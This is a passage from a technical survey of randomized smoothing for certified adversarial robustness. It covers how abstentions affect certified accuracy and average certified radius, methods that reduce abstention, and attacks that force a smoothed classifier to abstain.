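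The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and three public datasets of network traffic. Li fine-tuned each model on the original training examples plus two copies of each, with noise added only to the attacker-controlled features. Li certified predictions using CERTIFY with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001, 20 selection votes and 200 estimation votes. Each test set had 120 to 168 connections.

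The table gives the abstention rates. The last column is for models that Li trained on four noisy copies per example instead of two.

| Dataset and model | Noise on all features | Noise on controlled features | Controlled features, four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 68% | 8% | 16% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 44% | 14% | 6% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
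| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 76% | 78% | 12% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 27% | 60% | 3% |

In the first row, fitting the noise to the attacker lowered abstention from 68% to 8%, or from about 109 of the 160 connections to 12. The attacker controls 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018. The models were never trained with noise on the other 11, so the comparison puts uniform noise at a disadvantage.

Li also trained models with noise on all features, which makes the comparison fairer. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, Li reports that the fitted noise still reduced abstention by 19 points. The share certified correctly at radius 0.05 was 76% with the fitted noise and 57% with uniform noise. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 did better when both training and testing used uniform noise (99%, compared with 82% for the fitted noise). Most of the drop in abstention from 68% to 8% therefore came from matching the test noise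 to the training noise, not from choosing the attacker's features.

Uniform noise gives a guarantee against small changes to any feature, while the guarantee from fitted noise covers only the features on Li's list. Li leaves out features that an attacker can influence indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions.

Taking more votes removed few abstentions. With 200 votes, a class needs 123 to pass, or 61.5%, but with 1,000 votes about 55% is enough. Li compared the two sample sizes in a separate run with noise on the controlled features. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, abstention fell only from 9.4% to 8.8%. If inputs were spread evenly around the threshold, five times as many votes would have cut the rate by more than half. So on most of the connections where the model abstained, the candidate class must have had little more than half the votes, or fewer. The largest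 reduction was for Qwen3 on the same dataset, from 23.1% to 17.5%. With the same settings, Qwen3 had abstained on 14% in the main experiment, so differences of several points may not be meaningful.

Li reports abstention rates only at σ = 0.25, but other results give some indication of the effect of heavier noise. For LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021, the correct class won the vote on 87% or 88% of connections at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but the share certified correctly at radius 0.05 fell from 82% to 78% and then 72%. The gap, which grew from 6 to 15 points, consists of connections where the correct class won the vote but CERTIFY abstained or returned a smaller radius. The vote share needed for that radius falls as σ rises, so the votes must have become less decisive. With Qwen3, every connection in the same dataset was certified correctly at all three noise levels.

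A model can rarely abstain and still perform poorly. When Li fine-tuned LLaMA3 on one dataset and tested it on another, which had three classes, the model never abstained but was correct on only 33.3% of the connections, the same as random guessing.

### Training on noise

The usual way to make the votes more decisive is to train the base classifier on noisy inputs. This training aims to raise the logarithm of the probability that the classifier returns the correct class under noise. That probability is hard to optimize directly because a small change to the network usually leaves the returned class the same. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the returned class with the network's score for the correct class, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The smoothed target is then the logarithm of the average score under noise. Ordinary training on noisy copies raises the average logarithm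 of the score, which is a lower bound on that target.

The training noise should match σ. In an experiment at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues found that training at any other noise level lowered certified accuracy, and that too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

On RT-IoT2022, Li found that using four noisy copies instead of two lowered abstention from 78% to 12% for LLaMA3 and from 60% to 3% for Qwen3. The share certified correctly rose from 4% to 76% for LLaMA3 and from 10% to 69% for Qwen3. However, the same change raised LLaMA3's abstention rate on CIC-IDS-2018 from 8% to 16%, which Li attributes to over-regularization. Li trained each model only once, so some of that increase could be chance.

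Methods that make votes more consistent can increase the certified radius without producing more correct answers. Horváth and colleagues compared several such methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. With ordinary training on noisy images, the classifier was correct on 65.8% of images and had an average certified radius of 0.535, counting errors and abstentions as zero. Consistency training, which penalizes a model for answering differently on different noisy copies of an image, raised the average radius to 0.708 but lowered the share of correct answers to 63.2%.

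### Averaging several models

An ensemble reduces the effect of noise by averaging the scores of several models on each noisy copy. Consider the margin, the top class's score minus the runner-up's. With two classes, the top class gets the vote whenever the margin is positive. If the margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s across the noise, then

p_A = Φ(μ/s).

Averaging k models with the same mean margin leaves μ unchanged. Horváth and colleagues show that it multiplies the variance s² by

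(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between different models' responses to the same noise. For ten models and ζ = 0.5, the factor is 0.55. An input with p_A = 0.60 would then have p_A of about 0.63.

An ensemble is an inefficient way to resolve a near-tie between two classes. In the example, the number of votes needed for 90% power falls from about 520 to 290, but each vote takes ten model runs, so the total rises to 2,900 runs. Near a tie, the required number of votes is proportional to s², so the total number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + ζ(k − 1). An ensemble of equally good models therefore never saves runs on such an input. However, it can change p_A itself. With many classes, it can raise the top class from just below half the votes to just above, which additional votes cannot do.

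The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that CERTIFY answered correctly with one model and with ten.

| σ | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| 0.50 | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| 1.00 | 48.0% | 49.4% |

The middle row shows the classifier whose correct share did not change with a million votes. The gain was smaller at each higher noise level. Horváth and colleagues count abstentions together with errors, so some of the gain may come from corrected mistakes. If the average margin favors a wrong class, an ensemble also chooses that class more decisively, which lowers abstention without helping the user.

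Horváth and colleagues avoid some of the extra computation by skipping the remaining models when the first few agree on a noisy copy of the input. With ten models, skipping the last five when the first five agreed made certification 1.6 times faster without reducing the average certified radius.

### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove as much of the noise as it can. The classifier, which may have been trained only on clean images, then labels the result. The two networks together form the base classifier f, so the guarantees still hold.

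In tests by Horváth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, an existing classifier with a denoiser answered correctly on 76.4% of images, close to the 77.6% for a classifier trained on noise. Its votes were less decisive, since only 36.8% of images were certified at radius 0.5, compared with 45.6% for the noise-trained classifier. Combining four denoisers raised the certified share to 45.8%, but correct answers fell to 75.2%. Denoising can thus nearly replace training on noise for someone who wants to keep an existing classifier, but these figures do not measure its effect on the abstention rate.

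### Sending uncertain inputs to an ordinary model

Another option is to use a different model when the smoothed classifier has low confidence. ACES, the system in *Robust and Accurate*, combines a smoothed classifier with a more accurate ordinary model that runs on the clean input. For each noisy copy, it computes the entropy of the smoothed classifier's scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, and checks whether it is at most a threshold θ. The system treats the results of these checks as votes and applies CERTIFY to them and to the class votes, each at level α/2.

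If the entropy votes favor the smoothed classifier, the system returns its class and a radius, unless the class votes are inconclusive and the candidate has no clear majority, in which case it abstains. If they favor the ordinary model, the system returns that model's class without a radius. If the entropy votes are inconclusive, the system returns a class only if the class votes give the smoothed classifier a clear answer and the ordinary model agrees. Otherwise it abstains.

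The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5. The difference between the two middle columns is the share of images that PREDICT answered correctly but CERTIFY did not, almost always because CERTIFY abstained.

| θ | Sent to smoothed classifier | Correct, PREDICT | Correct, CERTIFY | Certified correctly at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
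| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 55.4% | 42.2% |

At θ = 0.1 the difference disappears, and the system is correct on 80.0% of the images instead of 57.2%. But the share certified at radius 1 falls from 42.2% to 28.2%, and the ordinary model's answers have no protection against small changes to the input. Routing lowers abstention by giving these unprotected answers when the smoothed classifier is uncertain, so it suits users who prefer an unprotected answer to none.

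## How abstentions are counted in certified accuracy

An abstention usually counts as a wrong answer when a smoothed classifier g is scored. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs for which g returns the true label and keeps returning it under every perturbation smaller than r. Nobody can evaluate g exactly, so papers report what Cohen and colleagues call approximate certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which CERTIFY does not abstain, returns the true label and gives a radius of at least r.

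An input on which CERTIFY abstains counts as an error at every radius, including r = 0. Cohen and colleagues call the certified accuracy at r = 0 the standard accuracy. For an ordinary classifier, standard accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly, but for a smoothed classifier, inputs that g classifies correctly still count as errors if CERTIFY abstains on them.

### Ten inputs, three ways of counting

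The table shows invented results for two models on the same ten inputs. The numbers are certified radii, which wrong answers can have too.

| Input | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct, 0.9 | correct, 0.9 |
| 2 | correct, 0.8 | correct, 0.7 |
| 3 | correct, 0.7 | correct, 0.6 |
| 4 | correct, 0.6 | correct, 0.4 |
| 5 | correct, 0.6 | correct, 0.3 |
| 6 | correct, 0.2 | correct, 0.2 |
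| 7 | abstains | correct, 0.1 |
| 8 | abstains | wrong, 0.2 |
| 9 | abstains | wrong, 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong, 0.3 | wrong, 0.5 |

The scores depend on what happens to Model X's three abstentions.

| Convention | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention as error, r = 0 | 60% | 70% |
| Abstention left out of the denominator, r = 0 | 86% | 70% |
| Abstention reported apart, r = 0 | 60% correct, 10% wrong, 30% abstained | 70% correct, 30% wrong, 0% abstained |
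| Abstention as error, r = 0.5 | 50% | 30% |

Model Y has the higher certified accuracy at r = 0 if abstentions count as errors, but Model X does if they are excluded. Model X also scores higher at r = 0.5 under the usual convention, because Model Y's correct predictions on inputs 4 and 5 have certified radii below 0.5.

Leaving abstentions out lets a model score well by answering rarely. A model that answered only input 1 would score 100%. Counting abstentions as errors gives a model no credit for abstaining on a hard input instead of getting it wrong. Reporting abstentions and errors separately lets readers decide how much worse an error is. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as an abstention, Model X's total penalty is c + 3 and Model Y's is 3c, so Model X is better when c is above 1.5.

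The same reversal occurs in real results. In the ImageNet experiment with PREDICT, accuracy was 65% with 100 votes, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000 when abstentions counted as errors. When abstentions were excluded, it was about 74%, 71% and 70%. All three runs estimate the same g, so the higher score for 100 votes is due only to which images PREDICT abstained on.

Li reports certified accuracy and the abstention rate separately, so readers can break down a difference between two methods. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 had a certified accuracy of 76% at radius 0.05 with noise on the attacker-controlled features and 4% with noise on all features.

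| Outcome at r = 0.05 | Noise on controlled features | Noise on all features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 76% | 4% |
| Abstained | 8% | 68% |
| Wrong, or radius too small | 16% | 28% |

Abstentions make up 60 points of the 72-point gap, so Li's conclusion that abstention accounts for most of it is arithmetically correct. But more answers would not necessarily have closed the gap. With noise on all features, only about one in eight of the answered connections was correct and certified, so many of the missing answers might also have been wrong.

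Li also reports "smooth accuracy", which gives credit whenever the correct class wins the vote, even if CERTIFY abstains. For LLaMA3 on RT-IoT2022, smooth accuracy was 36%, while certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 4%. CERTIFY abstained on 78% of the connections, which smooth accuracy does not reflect.

Khilji and colleagues keep all test images in the denominator of certified accuracy, including those on which the classifier abstains. They also keep rejected noisy copies in the denominator of each vote. This second choice matters more, because dropping rejected copies can make a certificate false. Dropping the abstentions would still give a valid figure, but it would measure accuracy among answered inputs.

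### Correcting for false certificates

Approximate certified accuracy can be too high because each certificate has a small chance of being false. Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues turns it into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. Suppose that CERTIFY runs once on each of m test inputs and that Y of them pass, meaning that CERTIFY returns the true label with a large enough radius. The proof has four steps:

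1. Let m_good be the number of inputs on which g really is correct and stable out to radius r, and m_bad the number of other inputs. The true certified accuracy is m_good/m.
2. A bad input can pass only through a false certificate, which has probability at most α. The number of bad inputs that pass, Y_bad, therefore has a mean of at most α · m_bad and a variance of at most α(1 − α) · m_bad.
3. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can exceed its mean. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

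   Y_bad ≤ α · m_bad + √(2 · m_bad · α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

4. At least Y − Y_bad of the inputs that passed are good, so m_good ≥ Y − Y_bad. Substituting the bound on Y_bad, writing m_bad as m − m_good in its first term and replacing it with m under the square root, and solving for m_good gives the result.

With probability at least 1 − ρ, then,

certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

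Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, or 245 images. With α = ρ = 0.001, the bound is

(0.49 − 0.0010 − 0.0053 − 0.0046) / 0.999 ≈ 0.4796,

or about 48%. At least 240 of the 245 certificates are therefore true, with 99.9% confidence. An exact binomial calculation does slightly better. If only 241 images were good, at least four of the other 259 would have to pass by error, which has a probability of about 0.00015. If 242 were good, three errors would be enough, and their probability of about 0.002 is too high to rule out. The exact bound is thus 242 images, or 48.4%.

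The correction shrinks as the test set grows. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it lowers a certified accuracy of 43% to 42.8%. The correction also grows with α, and at α = 0.01 the bound for the ImageNet example would be 46.3%. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for their 500 images, found that they almost overlapped, and left the correction out of their main results. The bound holds for one radius at a time, so a claim about k radii at once needs ρ/k in place of ρ.

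Theorem 6 covers only the randomness of the noise, with the 500 images held fixed. It does not cover the uncertainty about how well those images represent others. That uncertainty is larger, about 4 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence.

Sampling also causes an error in the other direction, which the theorem does not correct. CERTIFY abstains or returns too small a radius on some inputs that g classifies correctly and stably. To be certified at radius r, an input's p_A must exceed the threshold p₀ = Φ(r/σ) by roughly z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where z_α is 3.09 for α = 0.001. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies the resulting loss averaged over all thresholds from ½ to 1. By the normal approximation, this average is at most about z_α/√n, which is about 1 percentage point for 100,000 votes and 10 points for 1,000. With few votes, this loss can far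 exceed the correction for false certificates.

### Average certified radius

Many papers reduce the certified accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean radius over the test set, counting the radius as zero for every input the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. In the invented example, the ACR is 0.38 for Model X and 0.32 for Model Y.

The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. An abstention removes the area that a correct answer would have added, which is large for an easy input and almost nothing for a near-tie. Suppose g is correct on one input with p_A = 0.52, which gives a radius of 0.05σ. If a change in training turns that answer into an abstention, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.9913 on one easy input is enough to keep the average the same.

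Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the base model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

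The first argument is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius (ACR). If a classifier always returns the most common of K classes, it is correct on at least 1/K of the inputs. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius on those inputs is the largest that n votes can certify. This radius grows without limit as n increases, but very slowly in practice. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, this classifier would have an ACR of 0.19. It would need more than 10²⁹ votes per image to match the 0.56 of a network trained on noisy images.

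The problem is more realistic with two equally common classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier, which is wrong on half the inputs, with one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, increasing the number of votes changes the ranking of the two classifiers twice.

| Votes | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
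| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 votes the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 votes its ACR is 1.90, compared with about 1.27.

Their other main argument is that the metric gives researchers a reason to neglect hard inputs. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and raising the true class's probability from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing. To see whether this had affected training methods, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training on noisy images with several later methods on CIFAR-10. The later methods had higher ACRs but left more images on which the base classifier was almost always wrong under noise.

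They then built a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. It discards images that the network still mostly misclassifies partway through training, samples the remaining images more often if they have large radii, and searches for noise that fools the network on easy images. At σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, it discarded 9%, 20% and 42% of the training images. The table compares it at σ = 0.5 with ordinary noise training, consistency training and CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR among the earlier methods. The last four columns give certified accuracy.

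| Training method | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average certified radius (ACR) has the lowest certified accuracy at r = 0, more than 9 points below ordinary training. On ImageNet, the same approach achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR gain over ordinary training.

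Some of these results are weaker than they look. The lead over CAT-RS is clear at σ = 1 (0.844 against 0.815) but tiny at lower noise, and at σ = 0.25 the average over three training runs was 0.561, just below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. Discarding hard images did little harm by itself at σ = 0.5, where certified accuracy at r = 0 was 68.4%. Most of the loss came with the other two steps.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real. Someone who needs protection at radius 1.5 would be right to prefer any of the later methods to ordinary training. The objection is to an average that hides the results at small radii.

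There seems to be no published rebuttal, but the ACR remains in use. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) reports the ACR divided by σ, because the noise level depends on the scale of the model's inputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* analyzes the ACR alongside certified accuracy.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If n and α are fixed, papers can report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This is useful for comparing methods, but the points on the resulting curve can come from different classifiers. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy is 49% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3, with σ = 1, but none of their classifiers reached both.

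If the number of votes n and α vary, papers can report how the true class's probability under noise is distributed over the test set, estimated from 100,000 votes per input. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for other settings without running the model again. For σ = 1, a radius of 0.5, n = 100 and α = 0.01, an input needs a probability of about 0.81 to be certified. In one model, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 images reached this level, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

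Neither replacement separates errors from abstentions. If the true class has a probability of 0.3, CERTIFY may return a wrong class that has a probability of 0.6, or abstain because no class has a majority. Distinguishing the two requires reporting the abstention rate as well.

### When a refusal would look like a defense

In tests against an attacker, counting abstentions as failures to answer can make a defense look better than it is. For this reason, *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles abstention differently in two kinds of experiment. The paper uses smoothing to hide details of the input from someone who sees only the model's answer. If g gives the same answer for every input within distance R of a given input, that person cannot tell from the answer which of those inputs the user submitted.

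In one experiment, Jin and colleagues predict from health records whether a patient is at high risk and report certified radii. They count abstentions explicitly, because an input without a certificate has no valid radius and omitting it would overstate the protection. At σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the smoothed classifier abstained on 8.12% of the records when it used 1,000 votes and on 3.63% when it used 5,000.

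Accuracy rose from 81.95% to 84.21% at the same time, and Jin and colleagues conclude that more votes improve both privacy and usefulness. If their accuracy figure counts abstentions as errors, only about half of the additional answers were right, no better than guessing between two classes, and accuracy among the answered records fell from 89.2% to 87.4%.

The other experiment tests an attack that tries to reconstruct a recognizable face from a face classifier. The attacker submits artificial images, watches how small changes affect the returned label and adjusts the images accordingly. The smoothed model always returns the label with the most votes, however close the vote. If it could abstain, the attack might fail only because the model had stopped answering. With 100 votes per query and σ = 0.1, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%.

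Refusals therefore do not explain that reduction, but it is also not certified. A winner returned without a test can differ from g(x) with probability well above α, so the 4% is only a measurement against one attack. A deployed system that abstains might do better or worse, because refusals would deprive the attacker of labels but also indicate that an image is close to a class boundary.

### What a report should state

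Cullen and colleagues complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. Reporting a few settings and counts would remove much of the ambiguity in published scores.

The settings are n0, n, α and σ. A small n0 adds abstentions because the wrong candidate class is chosen more often, while n and α limit the largest possible radius. Certified accuracy plots often fall abruptly to zero at that limit, even when the classifier is stable at larger radii. Voráček shows that the drop is less sharp with a randomized Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses one extra random number to remove the usual bound's unnecessary conservatism. Papers should therefore also name the bound they use.

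Each accuracy figure should be reported with the procedure that produced it. For example, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25 has an accuracy of 65% under PREDICT with 100 votes and 67% under CERTIFY with 100,000. The abstention rate also depends on the procedure, so PREDICT's rate cannot be used to divide CERTIFY's remaining 33% into errors and abstentions. A majority vote without a hypothesis test is a third procedure, and its results should be labeled separately.

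Papers should report the shares of correct, wrong and abstained inputs together, along with the size of the test set. For example, Li's 76% comes from 160 connections and has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 82%.

Papers should also state which inputs a median or average radius includes. Li gives the median over inputs on which CERTIFY did not abstain. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 at σ = 0.25, this median is 0.456, the largest radius that 200 votes can certify. At least half of the answered connections must therefore have had unanimous votes, so the median would rise if CERTIFY drew more votes from the same model and they stayed unanimous.

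## Attacks that force abstention, and certificates that allow for it

Within the certified radius R, no perturbation can change the class that g returns. But the certificate does not guarantee that PREDICT will return an answer. A perturbation can still make the top two classes almost equally likely under the noise, and PREDICT then abstains on nearly every call. Cohen and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced PREDICT.

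Suppose σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, which gives a certified radius of 0.58. At worst, a perturbation of length r lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The table shows this lowest probability and the resulting chance that PREDICT returns the top class from 100 votes at α = 0.001, if a single rival gets all the other votes.

| Length of perturbation | Lowest probability of the top class | Chance that PREDICT returns it |
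|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | over 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 22% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | under 0.1% |

Forcing an abstention takes a smaller perturbation than forcing a wrong class. The class probabilities change gradually as the input moves, so a straight path from the input to a point where g returns another class passes through a tie. With a linear base classifier and 100 votes, PREDICT abstains more than half the time in a strip 0.21 wide around the boundary. With 10,000 votes the strip is only 0.02 wide, but an attacker who knows the model can still aim for it. The few answers PREDICT gives near the tie are wrong almost half the time, as the earlier calculation showed.

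Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can guide an attack, because they show where the predicted class cannot change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The same information would help an attacker who wants to force an abstention by finding a tie between classes.

### A radius within which an answer is likely

A stricter certificate can guarantee an answer as well as a class. Choose a threshold τ above ½ at which PREDICT returns the top class often enough, and require the top class's probability to stay at or above τ:

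Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) ≥ τ.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and solving for r gives the threshold radius

R_τ = σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

At τ = ½ this is the ordinary certified radius. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for any threshold between 0 and 1.

In the example, τ = 0.75 gives R_τ = 0.25 × (2.33 − 0.67), or about 0.41. With two classes and a probability of 0.75, the top class gets the required 67 votes out of 100 about 97% of the time. An attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.41 can therefore make PREDICT abstain on at most about 3% of calls.

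The 97% also holds with more than two classes, because two classes are the least favorable case. A winner with 67 of 100 votes passes the test no matter how the other 33 divide, since fewer votes for second place only lower the p-value.

In practice, the lower bound L from CERTIFY replaces p_A. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the candidate, L is about 0.989 and R_τ is about 0.40. The error level α applies once, to this certificate. Each later call of PREDICT has its own chance, up to 3%, of not returning the class.

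The two radii differ by σ Φ⁻¹(τ), which is the same for every input, so published results can be adapted by subtracting it. For example, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25. Subtracting 0.17 shows that, on these images, PREDICT with 100 votes keeps a 97% chance of returning the right class out to a distance of 0.58.

### How more votes narrow the gap

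With more votes, PREDICT can distinguish the top two classes when their probabilities are closer, so a lower τ is enough. In the table, σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and the 97% chance of an answer stay fixed.

| Votes | τ | R_τ | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.582 | 0.530 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.526 | 0.565 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.508 | 0.576 | 0.005 |

The distance lost is about 6.5σ/√n, so using a hundred times as many votes reduces it by a factor of ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first increase, to 1,000 votes. R_τ stays below the full 0.582 for any n, because some perturbations just inside the certified radius leave the classes too close for n votes to separate.

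CERTIFY also abstains when it picks the wrong candidate from its selection sample, so with n0 = 100 and two classes, a 97% chance of an answer requires τ to be close to 0.6, however many estimation votes CERTIFY draws. In the example, R_τ is then about 0.52, and only a larger n0 can raise it much further.

Like CERTIFY's ½ rule, the threshold rule is too strict when votes scatter over many classes. In the earlier example, where the top class has probability 0.45 and five others have 0.11 each, no τ above ½ gives a positive radius. Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a margin between the top class and its rivals instead. At distance r, a rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), while the top class's falls as before. With 1,000 votes and a normal approximation, the top class keeps at least a 97% chance of passing the test against any one rival out to about 0.36σ, while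 it is guaranteed to remain the top class out to about 0.55σ.

### When abstaining under attack is not an error

R_τ counts a forced abstention as a failure, but much of the research on classifiers that can abstain takes the opposite view. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) argue in *Playing it Safe* that a medical model under attack can call for further tests, and a self-driving car can stop or hand over to a human. Both outcomes are much better than acting on a wrong class.

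Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the usual formula for this view. Let h be a classifier that may abstain, y the true label, and r the largest perturbation that the attacker can make. Then

robust error with rejection = P(h(x) ≠ y, or h(x′) ∉ {y, abstain} for some x′ within distance r of x).

The probability is over test inputs. Abstaining on a perturbed input x′ is not an error. Abstaining on the clean input x does count as an error, because otherwise a classifier that always abstained would score perfectly.

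The ordinary certificate fits this definition well. If g(x) = y and r is less than R, then g also returns y at every x′ the attacker can reach, so PREDICT returns a wrong class there with probability at most α per call. The definition assumes that h gives a fixed output for each input, but PREDICT draws fresh noise on each call, so an attacker who repeats a query without limit will eventually get a wrong answer.

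### Abstaining near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi separate the formula into natural error and adversarial error. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the classifier predict a wrong class instead of abstaining. Their objective is natural error plus λ times adversarial error, so a larger λ favors abstaining.

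Their baseline starts from an ordinary classifier and abstains on every input within a distance s of its decision boundary. An attacker then has to push an input across the boundary and a further distance s beyond it. Let F(t) be the share of clean inputs that the original classifier gets wrong or that lie within t of the boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that

natural error = F(s), and adversarial error ≤ F(r − s).

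A wider band raises natural error and lowers the bound on adversarial error. Finding the exact distance to a neural network's boundary is infeasible, so the classifier attacks each input and abstains if the attack changes the predicted class within distance s.

They also trained networks with an extra output for abstaining, a method they call CARL. The training loss on a perturbed image is low if the network gives high probability to either the true class or the abstain output. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that can change each color value by up to 8/255.

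| Classifier | Correct, clean | Abstained, clean | Wrong, clean | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Band of 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Band of 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, less cautious | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, more cautious | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The measurements fit the theorem, which gives F(8/255) as both the natural error with the wider band and the limit on adversarial error without a band. The measured values are 50.3% and 50.9%. CARL does slightly better than the baseline at similar accuracy and does not need to attack each input at prediction time. The adversarial errors were measured with particular attacks, so stronger attacks could raise them.

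### The same band around a smoothed classifier

A smoothed classifier can use such a band with a proof instead of an attack. It runs CERTIFY and returns the class only if the certified radius is at least s, which is equivalent to requiring L to be at least τ = Φ(s/σ). For example, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 give s ≈ 0.17.

Suppose the class of a clean input x is stable out to radius R. If CERTIFY returns a different class at x′ with a true certificate of radius s, then g returns that different class everywhere within s of x′. The two stable regions cannot overlap, so x′ must be at least R + s from x. But the top class's probability stays at or above τ only out to R − s, the threshold radius R_τ. The band therefore moves the nearest wrong answer s farther from x and the nearest forced abstention s closer.

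| What the user needs | Guaranteed out to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The class, returned on most calls | R − s | 0.41 |
| The class of g unchanged | R | 0.58 |
| No wrong class returned, abstentions allowed | R + s | 0.75 |

The last row holds with probability at least 1 − α for each call to CERTIFY. The first row needs a probability slightly larger than τ to allow for sampling error, but with 100,000 estimation votes this changes the result by less than 0.01.

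The band also gives a guarantee that does not depend on p_A. Cullen and colleagues describe a form of global robustness in which any two inputs closer than some distance get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. Under the rule above, two inputs with different classes and true certificates must be at least 2s apart, or 0.34 in the example. This holds throughout the input space, including at inputs that g misclassifies.

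If the band is wider than R, the classifier abstains on the clean input. At s = R, the guarantee against wrong answers reaches 2R, but even a tiny perturbation may force an abstention. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves a general result with the same factor of two: a classifier that may abstain and is robust out to distance r can be turned into one that never abstains on the attacked inputs and is robust out to r/2.

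The construction searches within r/2 of the perturbed input for any point on which the original classifier does not abstain, and returns that point's class. The clean input is one such point, so the search succeeds. Any other point it finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the clean input, and within that distance the original classifier never returns a wrong class. The search can take impractically long, so the construction shows only what is possible in principle. It suggests that we should be skeptical of a detector claimed to resist attacks more than twice as large as any known classifier can handle.

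### What the proved trade-off assumes

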